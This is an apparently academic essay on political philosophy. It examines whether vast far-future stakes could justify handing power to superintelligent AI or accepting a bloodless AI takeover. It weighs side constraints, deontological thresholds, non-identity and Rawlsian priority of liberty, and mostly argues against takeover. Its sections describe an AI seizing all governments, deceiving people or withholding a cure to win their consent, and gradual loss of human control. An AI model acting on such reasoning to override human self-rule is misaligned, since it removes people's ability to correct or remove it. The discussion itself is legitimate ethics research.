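The evidence is weaker for the other half of the premise, that undemocratic procedures would avoid those mistakes. Lazar and Wallace (2025), in *Resisting the Authoritarian Temptation*, describe how Chinese officials have switched off air-quality monitors when pollution rose, or moved them to cleaner areas. Leaders who allow no criticism from below may not learn that their policies have failed. Schmidt and Barrett know of only one systematic attempt to measure how well governments pursue long-run goals, and it found a strong positive correlation with democracy. *Liberalism Forever* (2026) similarly argues that longtermists (people who give great weight to the far future) have underestimated how well ordinary liberal institutions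 could manage it.

All of this evidence concerns human governments, and superintelligent AI might do better than any of them. But a defender of hand-off who relies on Halstead's principle has to show that every feasible form of human direction would produce severe injustice and that AI direction would not. Showing that the AI-directed future would be better on average isn't enough. If both futures would contain severe injustice, the principle as Halstead states it gives no basis for choosing between them. The principle also concerns what procedures would actually do, so it has to be extended before people who have only probabilities can apply it.

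### Who is wronged by a merely good future

The more basic obstacle is that severe injustice triggers the exception, whereas the swamping argument rests mainly on forgone benefit. Suppose 10²⁴ people will live well under human direction, and AI direction would improve the average life by 1% of a good life. Under the swamping argument, human direction loses the equivalent of 10²² good lives. Under Halstead's principle, that loss doesn't trigger the exception unless it severely wrongs someone. Halstead acknowledges that an outcome could be very bad without violating anyone's rights, but he leaves such outcomes out because hybrid theorists think only other people's rights limit the right to democracy.

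So it matters whether failing to create a much better future is an injustice, and if so, to whom. As Schmidt and Barrett explain, justice usually concerns what people owe to one another, while a duty to do good need not be a duty to anyone in particular. A merely good future and a much better one would probably contain different people, so it is hard to identify anyone who has been wronged. The people in the merely good future have lost nothing, and those who would have lived in the better one will never exist. Philosophers call this the non-identity problem.

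One possible answer to the problem is that we have duties to future people whoever they turn out to be. A government that carelessly buries nuclear waste seems to wrong the people who later live above it, even if different people would have lived there under another policy. But Schmidt and Barrett report that many theories of justice between generations require only that future people reach some minimum standard. A future of good lives would easily meet that standard, and making that future ten times better would be generous but not required by justice.

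A stricter theory might make it unjust to leave future people worse off than necessary, and the choice between the hybrids would then matter. On the weaker hybrid, even a mild injustice justifies setting democracy aside, so the prospect of a merely good future might be enough to justify it. On the stronger hybrid, the shortfall would have to be a severe injustice, comparable to denying people their basic rights or enough to live on. That is hard to believe, because people in a merely good future would have both.

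People may also have a general duty to promote justice. If pressing a button would end injustice in a distant country, it seems that people ought to press it even if they have no special duties to anyone there. If this duty extends to the far future, the number of lives at stake makes it enormous. But Schmidt and Barrett point out that such a duty has odd implications. If the duty is to prevent injustice, it gives people some reason to hasten extinction, since injustice requires victims. If the duty is to create as much justice as possible, it may give them a reason to create more people who can be treated justly, although nobody thinks a country becomes more just simply because its population grows.

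The exception fits some astronomical dangers much better. Halstead counts factory farming as a severe injustice that democracies permit, and says that the vast majority of reasonable moral theories would agree. The same reasoning would apply if future voters let people torment conscious digital minds for profit. Adelstein has a similar fear, that humans will neglect digital minds, and here the size of the future would magnify real wrongs. But the exception would justify only what was needed to stop the abuse. A court, or an AI regulator with authority over the treatment of digital minds, might be enough, leaving humanity to decide everything else about its future.

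Extinction might also qualify as a grave injustice. Halstead lists failure to deal with existential risks among possible high-stakes errors, and a government that let everyone die through negligence would plainly wrong them. The deaths of eight billion people would be enough to establish that wrong, so the argument would not depend on the 10²⁴ people who might have followed. Their absence would make the outcome much worse, but it is much less clear that it would add to the injustice. Schmidt and Barrett ask whom we would have treated unjustly if no future people came to exist.

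### The threatened collapse into instrumentalism

Schmidt and Barrett warn that long-term stakes could turn every theory of democracy into instrumentalism. They describe Halstead's principle more broadly than he does, as the claim that very high moral stakes outweigh the intrinsic value of democracy. On that reading, the exception covers every institution that significantly affects the far future, and an equal say matters for its own sake only where the stakes are low. Halstead doesn't mention astronomical numbers, but he reaches a similar practical conclusion because he thinks severe injustice is already so common.

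Schmidt and Barrett's argument depends on replacing "severe injustice" with "very high stakes". Halstead mentions a version of high stakes instrumentalism that concerns value instead of justice, and says that utilitarians are committed to it. But utilitarians place no intrinsic value on democratic procedures, so they have no intrinsic commitment to democracy for high stakes to override. The theorists who value an equal say for its own sake accept an exception for violated rights, which does not cover forgone benefits.

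They may still find it hard to limit the exception to injustice. Halstead observes that most plausible theories of justice are also concerned with value. Suppose voters narrowly refused a free and harmless technology that would have doubled everyone's healthy lifespan for the next million years. If it would be right to overrule voters when they violate the rights of a few thousand people, it seems strange that a loss this large could never justify doing so. A hybrid theorist can reply that the voters were entitled to refuse, just as a patient is entitled to refuse a helpful treatment. This reply is more convincing when the loss falls on the voters themselves than when it falls on other people for a million years. The stakes principle goes further and says that high enough stakes override constraints of every kind. Accepting Christiano's or Cohen's limits on democracy does not require accepting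 that principle.

A good result also does not by itself give a government the right to bring it about. A government is legitimate if it has the right to rule, which means at least that its use of power is permissible. Different theorists base this right on the consent of the governed, a fair democratic procedure, or reasons that every reasonable citizen could accept. Schmidt and Barrett consider whether very high stakes could make an otherwise illegitimate government legitimate, and they expect most theorists to say no. Few think a state can become legitimate by doing enough good, though many agree that it can lose its legitimacy by acting badly enough.

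Ordinary life has the same asymmetry. A financial adviser who steals from a client loses the right to manage the client's money, but a stranger who secretly takes over the account doesn't gain that right by doubling its value. So even if an AI-directed future would be far better, whether anyone was entitled to impose it would be a separate question.

Some theorists tie legitimacy more closely to results. Allen Buchanan, for example, thinks a state is legitimate if it meets minimal standards of justice. Schmidt and Barrett suggest longtermists could extend his reasoning and require a legitimate state to pursue long-run value too. But if this requirement were also minimal, both a good human-directed future and a superb AI-directed one might meet it, and legitimacy would give no reason to prefer the second. Governments may also be able to protect the future without overruling anyone. In a survey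 Schmidt and Barrett cite, most legal professionals and laypeople thought the law should protect future people much more than it does.

### Emergencies that never end

Emergencies are the clearest case in which governments seem to gain powers because a threat is large. During the COVID-19 pandemic, democracies postponed elections and confined people to their homes, and many citizens accepted measures they would normally have considered intolerable. Mittiga (2021) argues in *Political Legitimacy, Authoritarianism, and Climate Change* that emergencies change what legitimacy requires.

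Mittiga distinguishes two levels of legitimacy. Foundational legitimacy depends on whether a government can keep its people safe, now and in the future, and supply essentials such as food and water. Contingent legitimacy depends on whether it uses its power in ways that people find acceptable, and those standards change. Robert Filmer argued that rulers derived their authority from their descent from Adam, whereas most people now expect elections and rights. In normal times a government can meet both demands. When they conflict, Mittiga gives priority to safety, because people must survive in order to live well together.

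Mittiga would allow such emergency powers only if no less authoritarian option remains, the measures have a reasonable chance of success, and they go no further than the threat requires. A government also could not claim these powers if it had created the threat itself. Within these limits, he thinks climate change might justify restricting meat-heavy diets, censoring climate disinformation, or setting up institutions that could overturn popular votes against carbon taxes. He presents the argument as a warning because he wants governments to act early enough that nobody needs such powers.

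Mittiga's reasoning could support emergency measures against a threat of extinction, but it gives little support to the swamping argument. He describes the foundational level as being about living and the contingent level as being about living well. An AI system that turned a good future into a much better one would be helping people live well, and he gives that aim no priority over democracy.

Lazar and Wallace object to using emergency powers even for climate change. They argue that a situation justifies such powers only if it is sudden, temporary, urgent and dangerous, because otherwise there is time to pass laws normally. They distinguish an emergency from a crisis, which "need have no temporal boundaries at all". They also argue that people who want to bypass democracy over the climate believe it is unwilling to act, rather than unable. Adelstein's prediction that humans will ignore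 good advice from AI is likewise about unwillingness. Lazar and Wallace note that the leaders of Germany's Weimar Republic used emergency powers so often to get round a deadlocked parliament that rule by decree came to seem normal, which made it easier for the Nazis to seize those powers in 1933.

Mittiga (2025), in *How to Confront No Ordinary Danger*, replies with the example of an asteroid that will probably hit the Earth by the end of the century. Preventing the collision would take decades of work, starting immediately. He thinks this is clearly an emergency, even though the threat is neither sudden nor brief. He also disputes Lazar and Wallace's claim that democracies handle climate change better, arguing that the few existing studies show no clear advantage for either kind of government. His preferred remedy is to give legal authority to citizens' assemblies, ideally with members chosen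 by lot. This would address a democracy's failures by making it more democratic, and Halstead's principle would permit it if it avoided severe injustice.

The asteroid example shows that an emergency need not be sudden and can last for decades, but not that it can last forever. Eventually the asteroid will either hit or miss, and the reason for special powers will disappear. The stakes of the far future have no such end point, because they will remain astronomical for as long as anyone can influence what happens to distant galaxies. The time of perils, if real, would end, but it might last for centuries, and the government with the special powers would probably be the one announcing that it was over. Mittiga notes that the United States has been in a continuous state of emergency since 2001 because of the threat of terrorism. Schmidt and Barrett add that even longtermists should fear a perpetual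 emergency, since it could allow a totalitarian government to entrench itself or fix mistaken values in place for a very long time.

### Institutions built to outlast the voters

A gentler approach would be to keep democracy and add institutions that protect the future. Schmidt and Barrett are fairly hopeful about this, but Gregory and Maheshwari argue that it cannot work. They think institutions designed around the far future would need five features: permanence, decisions that are hard to reverse, authority based on expertise, insulation from public pressure, and a rule that future people's interests prevail over present people's when the two conflict. They argue that democracy depends on regular elections, the freedom of later majorities to change course, rulers who answer to the people they govern, and a future that stays open to dispute.

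Gregory and Maheshwari test whether the two can be combined by replacing the features of democracy one at a time. A council for future generations whose members serve for life replaces officials who must stand for re-election. A rule requiring a 90% majority to change AI safety policy prevents ordinary majorities from repealing it. Officials answer to their own interpretation of what posterity needs, and expert panels fix society's long-term direction. Gregory and Maheshwari conclude that the result would no longer be a democracy, even if elections continued. They allow that the change might be justified, given what is at stake, but they object to the claim that nothing is lost.

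A reader replied that the five features would be desirable from a purely longtermist point of view but aren't necessary. A policy that an ordinary majority could repeal might still do a lot of good, and a society could spend 10% of its public resources on the far future while deciding democratically about the rest. This is a good answer for people who only want governments to give the future more weight. A defender of the swamping argument would find it harder to use, because that argument gives no reason to stop at 10% or to let voters repeal a policy that works.

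A hand-off that humans could not undo would have all the features that worry Gregory and Maheshwari. The reversible hand-off that Adelstein suggests for an early stage would preserve at least one feature of democracy. The same reader also gave longtermists their own reason to leave large decisions open, since later generations will probably know more about how to improve the future. That reason depends only on the value of outcomes, and it would no longer apply if AI systems came to know more than any later generation of voters.

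## A benevolent takeover and self-rule as a limit on action

Suppose that AI systems came to know more than any later generation of voters, and that one of these systems could take control of every government without asking anyone. It would kill no one, but no one could remove it afterwards. It would govern slightly better than humans would have, so the average life would go a little better for as long as people existed. The system might act on its own or at the direction of a small group of people.

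Many people would think this takeover wrong even after hearing how well it would turn out. According to the swamping argument, they object because they value self-rule highly, and a large enough future outweighs that value. But they may instead believe that no one is allowed to take control of other people in this way, even to produce a better future. Someone who believes this can accept every estimate of how much better the AI-directed future would be and still object to the takeover.

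### Why a limit differs from a large value

The American philosopher Robert Nozick discussed limits of this kind in *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974), where he called them side constraints. A goal is something to bring about as fully as possible, while a side constraint restricts what a person may do in pursuit of any goal. The two lead to different choices when breaking a rule once would stop others from breaking it more often. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Robert Nozick's Political Philosophy* gives the example of someone who can stop a murderer from killing three people only by killing a fourth, innocent person. If the goal were to minimize murders, that person should kill the fourth. Nozick holds that doing so would be wrong, because the constraint applies to a person's own actions.

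A takeover can have the same structure. Suppose two companies have AI systems that could seize control, and the more ruthless company will do so next year unless the kinder one does it first. If self-rule is only a value, the kinder company should go ahead. Humanity will lose its self-rule either way, so the procedural value, P, does not affect the comparison, however large it is. If self-rule is a side constraint, the kinder company may do a great deal to stop its rival, but it may not rule the world in its rival's place.

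Nozick believes in constraints because people lead separate lives. Someone who has a painful operation now to avoid worse pain later gets the benefit themselves. When a society makes one person suffer so that others gain, that person gets none of the benefit. According to the encyclopedia entry, a utilitarian can reply that it is rational to prefer a smaller harm to a larger one, no matter who bears it.

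A benevolent takeover raises a different problem for Nozick, because it might not sacrifice anyone. Suppose it left everyone then living better off, even counting their dislike of it. In one chapter, Nozick suggests that people may sometimes cross another person's boundaries without consent if they fully compensate that person. By that standard, an AI could take control if it compensated people generously enough. Elsewhere he treats a right as a right to choose, like an owner's right to refuse to sell at any price. Only this stronger kind of right rules out a benevolent takeover, and according to the encyclopedia entry, his case for it is suggestive but not compelling.

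Ordinary life may support the stronger right better than Nozick's theory does, since adults don't lose the right to manage their own affairs when someone wiser offers to take over. Extending this right to humanity requires a further argument, because Nozick's rights belong to individuals, who could assert them against a majority as well as against an AI. Someone could treat collective self-rule as a side constraint, as Nozick treats individual rights, but would need other reasons for protecting it.

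Nozick also left open whether constraints are absolute, allowing in a footnote that they might be violated to avoid "catastrophic moral horror". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy mentions this exception only in passing, but it matters a great deal when the stakes are astronomical.

### How a threshold lets the large numbers back in

Philosophers call a moral theory deontological if it forbids some acts even when they would have the best results. Many deontologists think these prohibitions give way when enough is at stake. *Deontology at the Threshold* (Alexander 2000) describes a view on which no one may torture an innocent person to save two or three others, but doing so becomes permissible or even mandatory once enough lives are at risk. The number at which this happens is the threshold. *Three Worries about Moderate Deontology* (Cook 2017) quotes Thomas Nagel's suggestion that killing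 an innocent person might be permissible if it were the only way to prevent the deaths of fifty.

Suppose the constraint against takeover gives way once a million good lives' worth of good is at stake. If the future will contain 10¹⁴ lives, the takeover reaches the threshold when the welfare gap, g, is

10⁶ ÷ 10¹⁴ = 10⁻⁸

of a good life. That is one hundred-millionth, or about 25 seconds of an eighty-year life. In a future of 10²⁴ lives, a few billionths of a second would be enough.

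If T is the threshold, the takeover becomes permissible when N × g > T, which is the swamping argument's formula with T in place of P. So if gains of every size count towards the threshold, a constraint with a finite threshold still permits the takeover once N is large enough.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Deontological Ethics* distinguishes absolute constraints, which never give way, from constraints that give way once the stakes pass a threshold. That threshold may be fixed or may rise with the seriousness of the wrong. The table applies all three versions to the takeover. Its rising threshold is an assumed one million good lives at stake for each of the eight billion people who would lose their say.

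| Type of constraint | Good needed to justify the takeover | Gap needed if there will be 10¹⁴ lives | Gap needed if there will be 10²⁴ lives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed threshold | 10⁶ good lives | 25 seconds of life | A few billionths of a second |
| Rising threshold | 8 × 10¹⁵ good lives | 80 good lives | 20 seconds of life |
| Absolute | No amount is enough | No gap is enough | No gap is enough |

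The main objection to a fixed threshold is that any number seems arbitrary, whether it is 900,000, a million or two million. Cook replies that people can locate thresholds by consulting common moral intuitions. That may work for killing one person to save fifty, but few people have any intuition about 10¹⁴ people gaining 25 seconds each. Fixed thresholds can also be manipulated. If the number of people in danger is one below the threshold, it might be permissible to pull another person into danger and then kill someone innocent to save them all. Similarly, if extra happy lives count as a benefit, a would-be ruler one life short of the threshold could reach it by planning to create one more happy person.

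A rising threshold makes the takeover much harder to justify, because the takeover wrongs so many people at once. If humanity stays on Earth, no realistic improvement would be enough. The usual objection is that such a threshold turns the constraint back into a value. Requiring a million good lives to justify each wrong looks much like counting each wrong as the loss of a million good lives. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy suggests that this version may always give the same verdicts as a theory that judges acts by their results but gives extra weight to the wrongs a person commits. A larger future can then outweigh the wrong, as the last column shows, unless the number of people wronged grows with the future.

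An absolute constraint avoids weighing self-rule against astronomical stakes, but many people find its implications absurd. Immanuel Kant endorsed the saying "do justice though the world perish", but few would agree if torturing one person were the only way to find a hidden nuclear device and save a million others. Likewise, an absolute constraint against takeover would forbid one even if human governments were about to cause extinction and nothing else could stop them.

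Cook argues that a theory with thresholds remains deontological because the thresholds are so high that people rarely reach them. In practice, its supporters would nearly always agree with absolutists. Astronomical stakes could make reaching the thresholds common. Raising the chance of a future with 10¹⁴ lives by one in a hundred million is worth a million lives in expectation. Many ordinary policies might do that, so constraints with thresholds of a million lives would constantly give way. Someone who wants to keep these constraints must either set the thresholds astronomically high or restrict what counts towards them.

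### Whether the stakes principle covers a takeover

Even if improving the far future does the most good, people might not be obliged to do it, so Greaves and MacAskill devised the stakes principle to link the value of an action to a duty to take it. Under the 2021 version, people ought to choose a near-best option when the stakes are very high, no serious side constraint rules it out, and any personal sacrifice is comparatively minor. Greaves and MacAskill support the principle with examples such as wartime, when people may no longer be entitled to consume luxuries, live with their families or avoid serious risks.

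Their 2019 draft made a bolder claim, which Mogensen states in *Staking Our Future* as the principle that constraints themselves tend to become insignificant when the stakes are high. The difference matters a great deal for a takeover. It hardly matters for most of the decisions Greaves and MacAskill have in mind, such as which charity to support or which career to choose, because funding research on AI safety, for example, doesn't violate anyone's rights.

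In a note, Greaves and MacAskill ask whether their reasoning would justify atrocities, such as the use of the guillotine in the French Revolution if the revolution eventually made the world more democratic. They think not, for two reasons. First, serious constraints against such acts may be absolute or nearly so, or may at least require more than a good expected result to override. Second, there is almost always another way to do a similar amount of good. France could have become a liberal democracy without the Reign of Terror.

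A bloodless takeover is less terrible than the guillotine, but it still seems to violate a serious side constraint. Someone might object that many people's daily lives would hardly change, but the same argument would excuse a foreign power that annexed a peaceful country and governed it well. Most people would consider that a serious wrong even if no one died, and the takeover would annex every country permanently. It therefore seems to fail the 2021 principle's proviso about side constraints, in which case the principle gives no verdict on it and anyone who wants to defend the takeover needs the bolder version.

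The point about alternatives helps less against the swamping argument. AI systems that only gave advice might achieve 99% of the improvement that a takeover would. But if there will be 10²⁴ lives and a takeover would improve each by 1% of the value of a good life, the missing 1% of that improvement is still worth 10²⁰ good lives. An alternative that does a "similar" amount of good satisfies people who already believe in the constraint, but answering the swamping argument requires one that does just as much good.

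### High stakes without a duty

Mogensen argues that the bolder principle is false. He uses a well-known example in which Jones is trapped in the transmitter room of a television station, receiving painful electric shocks. To rescue him, someone must interrupt the broadcast of a World Cup match with an hour left. Many people think we should rescue Jones no matter how many viewers are watching.

Mogensen rejects the explanation that viewers' small pleasures can never add up to something more valuable than ending Jones's pain. It would be better to spare a large number of people slightly milder pain than to spare Jones, better still to spare a much larger number a still milder harm, and so on until the harm is only the viewers' annoyance. If each step is an improvement, the outcome in which enough viewers enjoy the match is better than the one in which Jones is rescued.

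It does not follow that we ought to leave Jones there. Even if we ought to do A rather than B, and B rather than C, it may be false that we ought to do A rather than C. For example, you ought to divert a train so that it kills one person instead of five. You also ought to let it kill the five rather than push someone into its path who would stop it but survive with terrible injuries. But it would be wrong to conclude that you ought to divert the train and kill someone rather than push that same person, who would survive the push. If Mogensen is right, we ought to rescue Jones however large the total value at stake. A constraint against seizing control could hold in the same way, however large the total.

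Mogensen, however, thinks the central difficulty is the non-identity problem, in which a choice that produces a worse future may leave nobody worse off. In his example, Hiroko has an infection that will clear up within a year. If she conceives now, her child will be born blind, but if she waits, she will have a different child, who can see. Mogensen assumes, as most people do, that blindness lowers a person's welfare. He accepts that it would be better if Hiroko waited, but doubts that she has to.

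Mogensen compares two other choices. If Hiroko could have only a blind child or no child, she would be free to have the child. If she could have only a sighted child or no child, she would be free to have none. It is hard to explain why she may choose a blind child over none, and none over a sighted child, but not a blind child over a sighted one. Mogensen presents this as a reason to demand an explanation, rather than as a proof.

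Hiroko's choice does not involve enormous stakes, but repeating it could. If she may conceive without waiting once, she presumably may do so every time she faces the same choice. With enough repetitions, the total difference in value becomes arbitrarily large, and she is still free to choose the worse option. He adds that people are most inclined to see a duty when the child would otherwise fall below some normal standard. Hardly anyone thinks parents must wait to have a child with unusually sharp senses. Most improvements to the distant future would be like this last case, because they would replace people who would live well with others who would live even better.

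The takeover fits this description. If eight billion living people each gain a hundred-millionth of a good life, leaving out everyone who is not yet alive reduces the benefit from a million good lives to 80. To reach the threshold, the takeover, which takes power from these same people, would have to give each of them the equivalent of nearly four more days of good life.

Greaves and MacAskill reply that this reasoning would also excuse governments that ignored climate change. Almost all the expected damage will fall on people not yet born, and every serious climate policy will affect which people are born. Governments clearly ought to act anyway, so non-identity cannot cancel every duty to the future. But climate change may leave people hungry or homeless, whereas the people in this human-directed future would have slightly less good lives than other people might have had.

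Mogensen still has to explain how an enormous amount of value could fail to create a duty. He distinguishes between a reason's strength in making an act permissible and its strength in making it obligatory. You may break a promise to meet a friend for lunch in order to save a stranger's life at great personal risk. If you had made no promise, you could stay at home playing video games instead of taking that risk. But you may not break the promise in order to play video games. So saving a life at great risk is a reason strong enough to justify breaking a promise, but too weak to require you to give up an afternoon of video games. Mogensen suggests that our reason to create happy lives can likewise justify acts but never require them.

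This would mean that nobody has a duty to carry out the takeover, but it might still be permissible. Mogensen suggests that the better a happy life is, the more it can justify an act. He does not consider takeovers, but his suggestion might help justify this one, because the lives under AI rule would be better. Someone who accepts his view and believes in the constraint would have to add that benefits to people who don't yet exist cannot justify violating it.

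### Gains too small to count

A more direct defence is to limit how far small gains can be added up. Heikkinen (2022), in *Strong Longtermism and the Challenge from Anti-Aggregative Moral Views*, observes that in the examples that make the stakes principle plausible, each person helped has a claim at least as strong as that of the person harmed. When someone lies to save ten lives, each of the ten has a much stronger claim than the person who hears the lie, and when someone kills one person to save thousands, the claims are equal. But suppose you could prevent every broken fingernail in the history of the universe by leaving one person to die. The total harm prevented might be enormous, yet nobody's claim to an unbroken nail comes close to the dying person's claim to rescue.

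On partially aggregative views, claims add up only when they are close enough in strength to the strongest competing claim. Ten people facing severe disability can outweigh one facing death, but no number of people with headaches can. *Longtermism, Aggregation, and Catastrophic Risk* (Curran 2022) proposes that a smaller harm counts against a greater one only if a person could permissibly avoid the smaller harm rather than spare someone else the greater one. Nobody may let a stranger die to avoid a headache, so headaches don't count against deaths.

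Suppose a future person could give up 25 seconds of life to save a stranger from living permanently under rulers the stranger never accepted and could not remove. Refusing would seem outrageously selfish. By Curran's test, gains of 25 seconds therefore don't count against the loss of self-rule, whether 10¹⁴ people receive them or 10⁴⁵.

The test gives less protection as the welfare gap grows. If AI direction would make everyone's life twice as good, a future person might well refuse to give up half their welfare for a stranger's political freedom. Such people's claims would then count and could be added together. So limits on aggregation defeat the swamping argument in its most striking form, where the gap is close to zero, but not in every form. These limits may also rule out appeals to the gains from creating more people. Heikkinen suggests that coming into existence may benefit a person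 less than escaping extreme poverty does, so even a vast number of additional lives might not produce claims strong enough to count.

Curran also argues that very small chances of large benefits create only weak claims. In her example, a philanthropist can pay for treatment that will save ten dying patients, or fund AI research that will halve a one-in-a-million risk of a catastrophe in a country of 100 million people. The research saves 50 lives in expectation, but it would actually save either everyone in the country or no one. Each person's claim is tiny if we consider their chances beforehand. It is still tiny if we consider what would happen to the victims, because we must discount each death to reflect how little the research reduces its probability. If the risks were independent, about 50 more people would die without the research, and their claims would be strong.

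Many of the dangers that might justify a takeover, such as extinction, affect everyone together. A takeover with a one-in-a-million chance of preventing extinction could save many lives in expectation, yet each person would have only a weak claim in its favour. If the takeover would prevent an otherwise almost certain extinction, everyone's claim would be as strong as possible.

Critics of the stakes principle disagree about how much priority to give people we can identify. Mogensen thinks absolute priority would be very implausible, because we would have to save one dying patient instead of vaccinating an entire population against a deadly disease. Greaves and MacAskill similarly argue that a Briton might have had a duty to fight in the Second World War, even though fighting would have given any particular other person only a tiny expected benefit. They concede that none of their examples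 involves giving up a chance to save many identified people. In a takeover, the losers are easy to identify because they include everyone alive.

Repeated choices are another difficulty for these views. Suppose AI rule brought the same future people a million separate improvements, each worth 25 seconds of good life. Refusing each one as too small to count would deprive every person of more than nine months. Heikkinen thinks longtermists should argue against limits on aggregation rather than accommodate them, since so many longtermist projects depend on small benefits or small chances.

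### What a defence of the principle can show

Defenders of the 2021 principle can answer that it is less radical than critics make it sound. It applies only when no serious constraint stands in the way, so even an absolutist could accept it. If you could press a button to send a robot lifeguard to a drowning stranger at no cost to you, it would be indecent to refuse because your own cause is music. If a second button supported the arts and only one of the two could work, perhaps you would be free to choose the arts, but surely not if the first button prevented a genocide.

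They can also question whether duty is the right focus. A good person wants to act well, not just avoid wrongdoing. Even if Mogensen is right that improving the far future is never obligatory, someone deciding where to give money still has a powerful reason to choose the option that does much more good.

This is a good defence of the principle as a guide to charity, but it doesn't support a takeover. The first reply succeeds because it leaves serious constraints in place. The second explains why people should do more than duty requires, but not why they may do what duty forbids, such as giving away other people's money.

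It is harder to say what someone who refuses to seize control should hope for. If the takeover would make the future better, it seems odd to say that you ought not to do it but should be pleased if someone else does. One answer is that the seizure is itself a bad part of that future. But if it is only finitely bad, it must again be weighed against the welfare gained. It may be better to accept the oddity. Many people whose grandparents met because of a war are glad to exist, but would not have started the war to bring that about.

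### Preventing a catastrophe and adding a benefit

Most deontologists who accept thresholds have disasters in mind. Cook defines moderate deontology as the view that people may violate constraints only to prevent sufficiently bad consequences. The Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy (2011) similarly says that some deontologists allow exceptions, especially when there is no other way to avoid catastrophe. On this understanding, a threshold of a million lives means a million deaths or similarly grave harms, not a million lives' worth of small improvements. A surgeon might be justified in killing one patient to save a city from plague, but would not be justified in doing so to make the city's healthy residents slightly happier, however large the city was.

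If only preventing serious harm counts toward the threshold, a takeover that made a good future slightly better would never approach it. But very large futures also contain a great deal of harm. Mogensen observes that if humanity continues, some people will have lives so full of suffering that they are not worth living. If this happened to only one person in a hundred million, a future of 10¹⁴ lives would include a million such people. A takeover that prevented all those lives would reach the threshold without making anyone else better off.

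The other objections do little to block this argument. The claims involved are not small, and Mogensen favours a version of his view in which reasons to prevent miserable lives can create duties, even though reasons to create happy ones cannot. The case for a takeover is therefore much stronger if it would prevent terrible suffering than if it would give everyone a small gain.

Two further conditions, necessity and certainty, still make such a takeover hard to justify. Absolutists are troubled most by cases in which violating a constraint is the only way to prevent a disaster and is certain to succeed. An AI that could cure a terrible disease could publish the cure without ruling the world. And no one could be close to certain that a ruler whom nobody can remove would stay benevolent for thousands of centuries.

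### Seizing control and receiving it

A person can waive a right. Nozick's rights forbid punching someone in the nose, but a boxer who agrees to a match gives the opponent permission. Similarly, if people agreed to let AI systems make their decisions, the arrangement would not violate the constraint, even if everything that happened afterwards were the same as after a takeover. A constraint differs from a value in this respect too, because if what matters is how much self-rule there is, humanity loses it in both cases.

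The constraint allows governments to take advice from AI systems, or to delegate decisions that they could later take back, as in the early hand-off that Adelstein suggests. It forbids an AI from seizing control, and a company or state from using an AI to do so. It also forbids hand-offs that only look voluntary. If an AI deceived people about its aims, or withheld a cure until they gave in, their agreement would not count. A company also could not let the public hand power to a virtuous AI and then take control of the AI, because the public would not have agreed to be ruled by the company.

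A vote for a hand-off that nobody could reverse is a harder case. Nozick dismisses the idea that people consent to a government just by living under it. If each person's right can be given up only with that person's agreement, a single refusal among eight billion people would block the hand-off. Most democratic theorists allow a majority to bind a minority, but the minority can accept this partly because it may win the next vote, and there would be no next vote after this hand-off.

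Later generations could not consent to the hand-off, and the non-identity problem would make it hard to show that the hand-off had left them worse off. They would have a complaint only if ruling people without their consent wrongs them even when they lose nothing by it. The constraint against a benevolent takeover depends on the same strong right.

Humanity might also give up control without deciding to. People could hand over one choice after another, each for a good reason, until they no longer understood enough to take any of them back. If no one deceived or forced them, it is hard to say who violated the constraint, or when. A side constraint limits what people may do to one another, so it does not oblige them to keep their self-rule. Anyone who thinks that losing self-rule gradually or by vote would be terrible must see it as something valuable as well as a constraint, and if that value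 is finite, a large enough future can outweigh it.

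## Rawls's priority of political liberty under existential risk

People who value self-rule can avoid that result by giving it lexical priority, so that no gain in welfare makes up for any loss of self-rule. Dictionaries order words this way, putting "azure" before "banana" because of the first letter, whatever letters follow. If self-rule comes first and welfare second, a human-directed future ranks above an AI-directed one however large the future is and however wide the welfare gap, g.

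The American philosopher John Rawls coined the term and gave the idea its best-known political use. In *A Theory of Justice* (1971), he ranks the basic liberties, including political liberty, above economic gains.

### Why Rawls puts liberty first

Rawls asks which principles of justice people would agree on if they did not know their own wealth, talents, religion or place in history. He calls this imagined situation the original position, the people in it the parties, and their lack of knowledge the veil of ignorance. He argues that they would adopt two principles. The first guarantees every citizen the same basic liberties, such as freedom of conscience and equal political liberty, which includes an equal vote and equal access to public office. The second permits economic inequality only if it benefits the worst off and everyone has a fair opportunity to reach the better positions. The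 basic liberties have lexical priority over economic gains, so a society may not take the vote from some citizens to make everyone richer, however much richer they would become.

Rawls thinks people have a fundamental interest in developing two moral powers: a sense of justice, and the ability to form and pursue their own idea of a good life. The basic liberties protect these powers in a way that extra income cannot. Equal political liberty also supports self-respect, because citizens with an equal say can see that their society treats them as equals.

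Porter and Gibbons (2024) point out in *Existential risk and equal political liberty* that Rawls gives political liberty priority only in favourable circumstances, where a society has the material and social conditions people need to develop their moral powers. A poorer society may have to suspend equal political liberty. Rawls also mentions a principle that takes priority over the liberties and requires society to meet citizens' basic needs, at least as far as necessary for them to understand and use their rights.

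The swamping argument mostly concerns gains to people well above that level, and Rawls refuses to trade liberty for such gains. But applying his ranking here means extending it a long way, because he compares citizens' liberties only with the incomes of citizens in the same society.

### Whether democracy is the safest system

Porter and Gibbons challenge the ranking using Rawls's own theory. They define an existential catastrophe as one that would permanently destroy humanity's ability to develop and exercise the two moral powers. Extinction would do this, and so would inescapable universal oppression. The parties in Rawls's original position do not know which generation they belong to, and they must choose principles they would want every earlier generation to have followed. No generation would want its predecessors to have followed principles that endangered its existence, so the parties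 would care greatly about reducing existential risk.

The parties also know general facts about politics, and some of these give them reason to doubt democracy. One vote almost never changes a result, so voters have little incentive to study difficult issues or give up false beliefs they find comfortable. Politicians who want to be re-elected favour policies with quick, visible benefits. Voters and politicians can therefore easily neglect existential risks, most of which are complicated, individually unlikely and far off. For example, the chance that a stellar explosion will destroy humanity in the next century is about one in a billion. Yet the philosopher Toby Ord, whose estimates Porter and Gibbons cite, puts the total existential risk for the century at about one in six.

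Porter and Gibbons conclude that the parties have reason not to make democracy a requirement of justice. They propose political experimentalism, under which societies may try non-democratic systems that respect all the other liberties. For example, better-informed citizens might have more political influence, or citizens chosen by lot might replace elected politicians. Porter and Gibbons compare the parties to someone betting on several horse races who sees one horse hobble past with three legs in casts. The bettor can doubt that this horse will win every race without knowing which horses will win.

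They do not claim to know which system would minimise existential risk, or even to know that democracy would not. They also argue only that the parties have a significant reason to drop the requirement, which other reasons might outweigh. In particular, they leave open the argument from self-respect, which they call Rawls's most important argument for equal political liberty. In a note, they say they believe such arguments fail and would not outweigh existential risk even if successful, but they defend neither claim.

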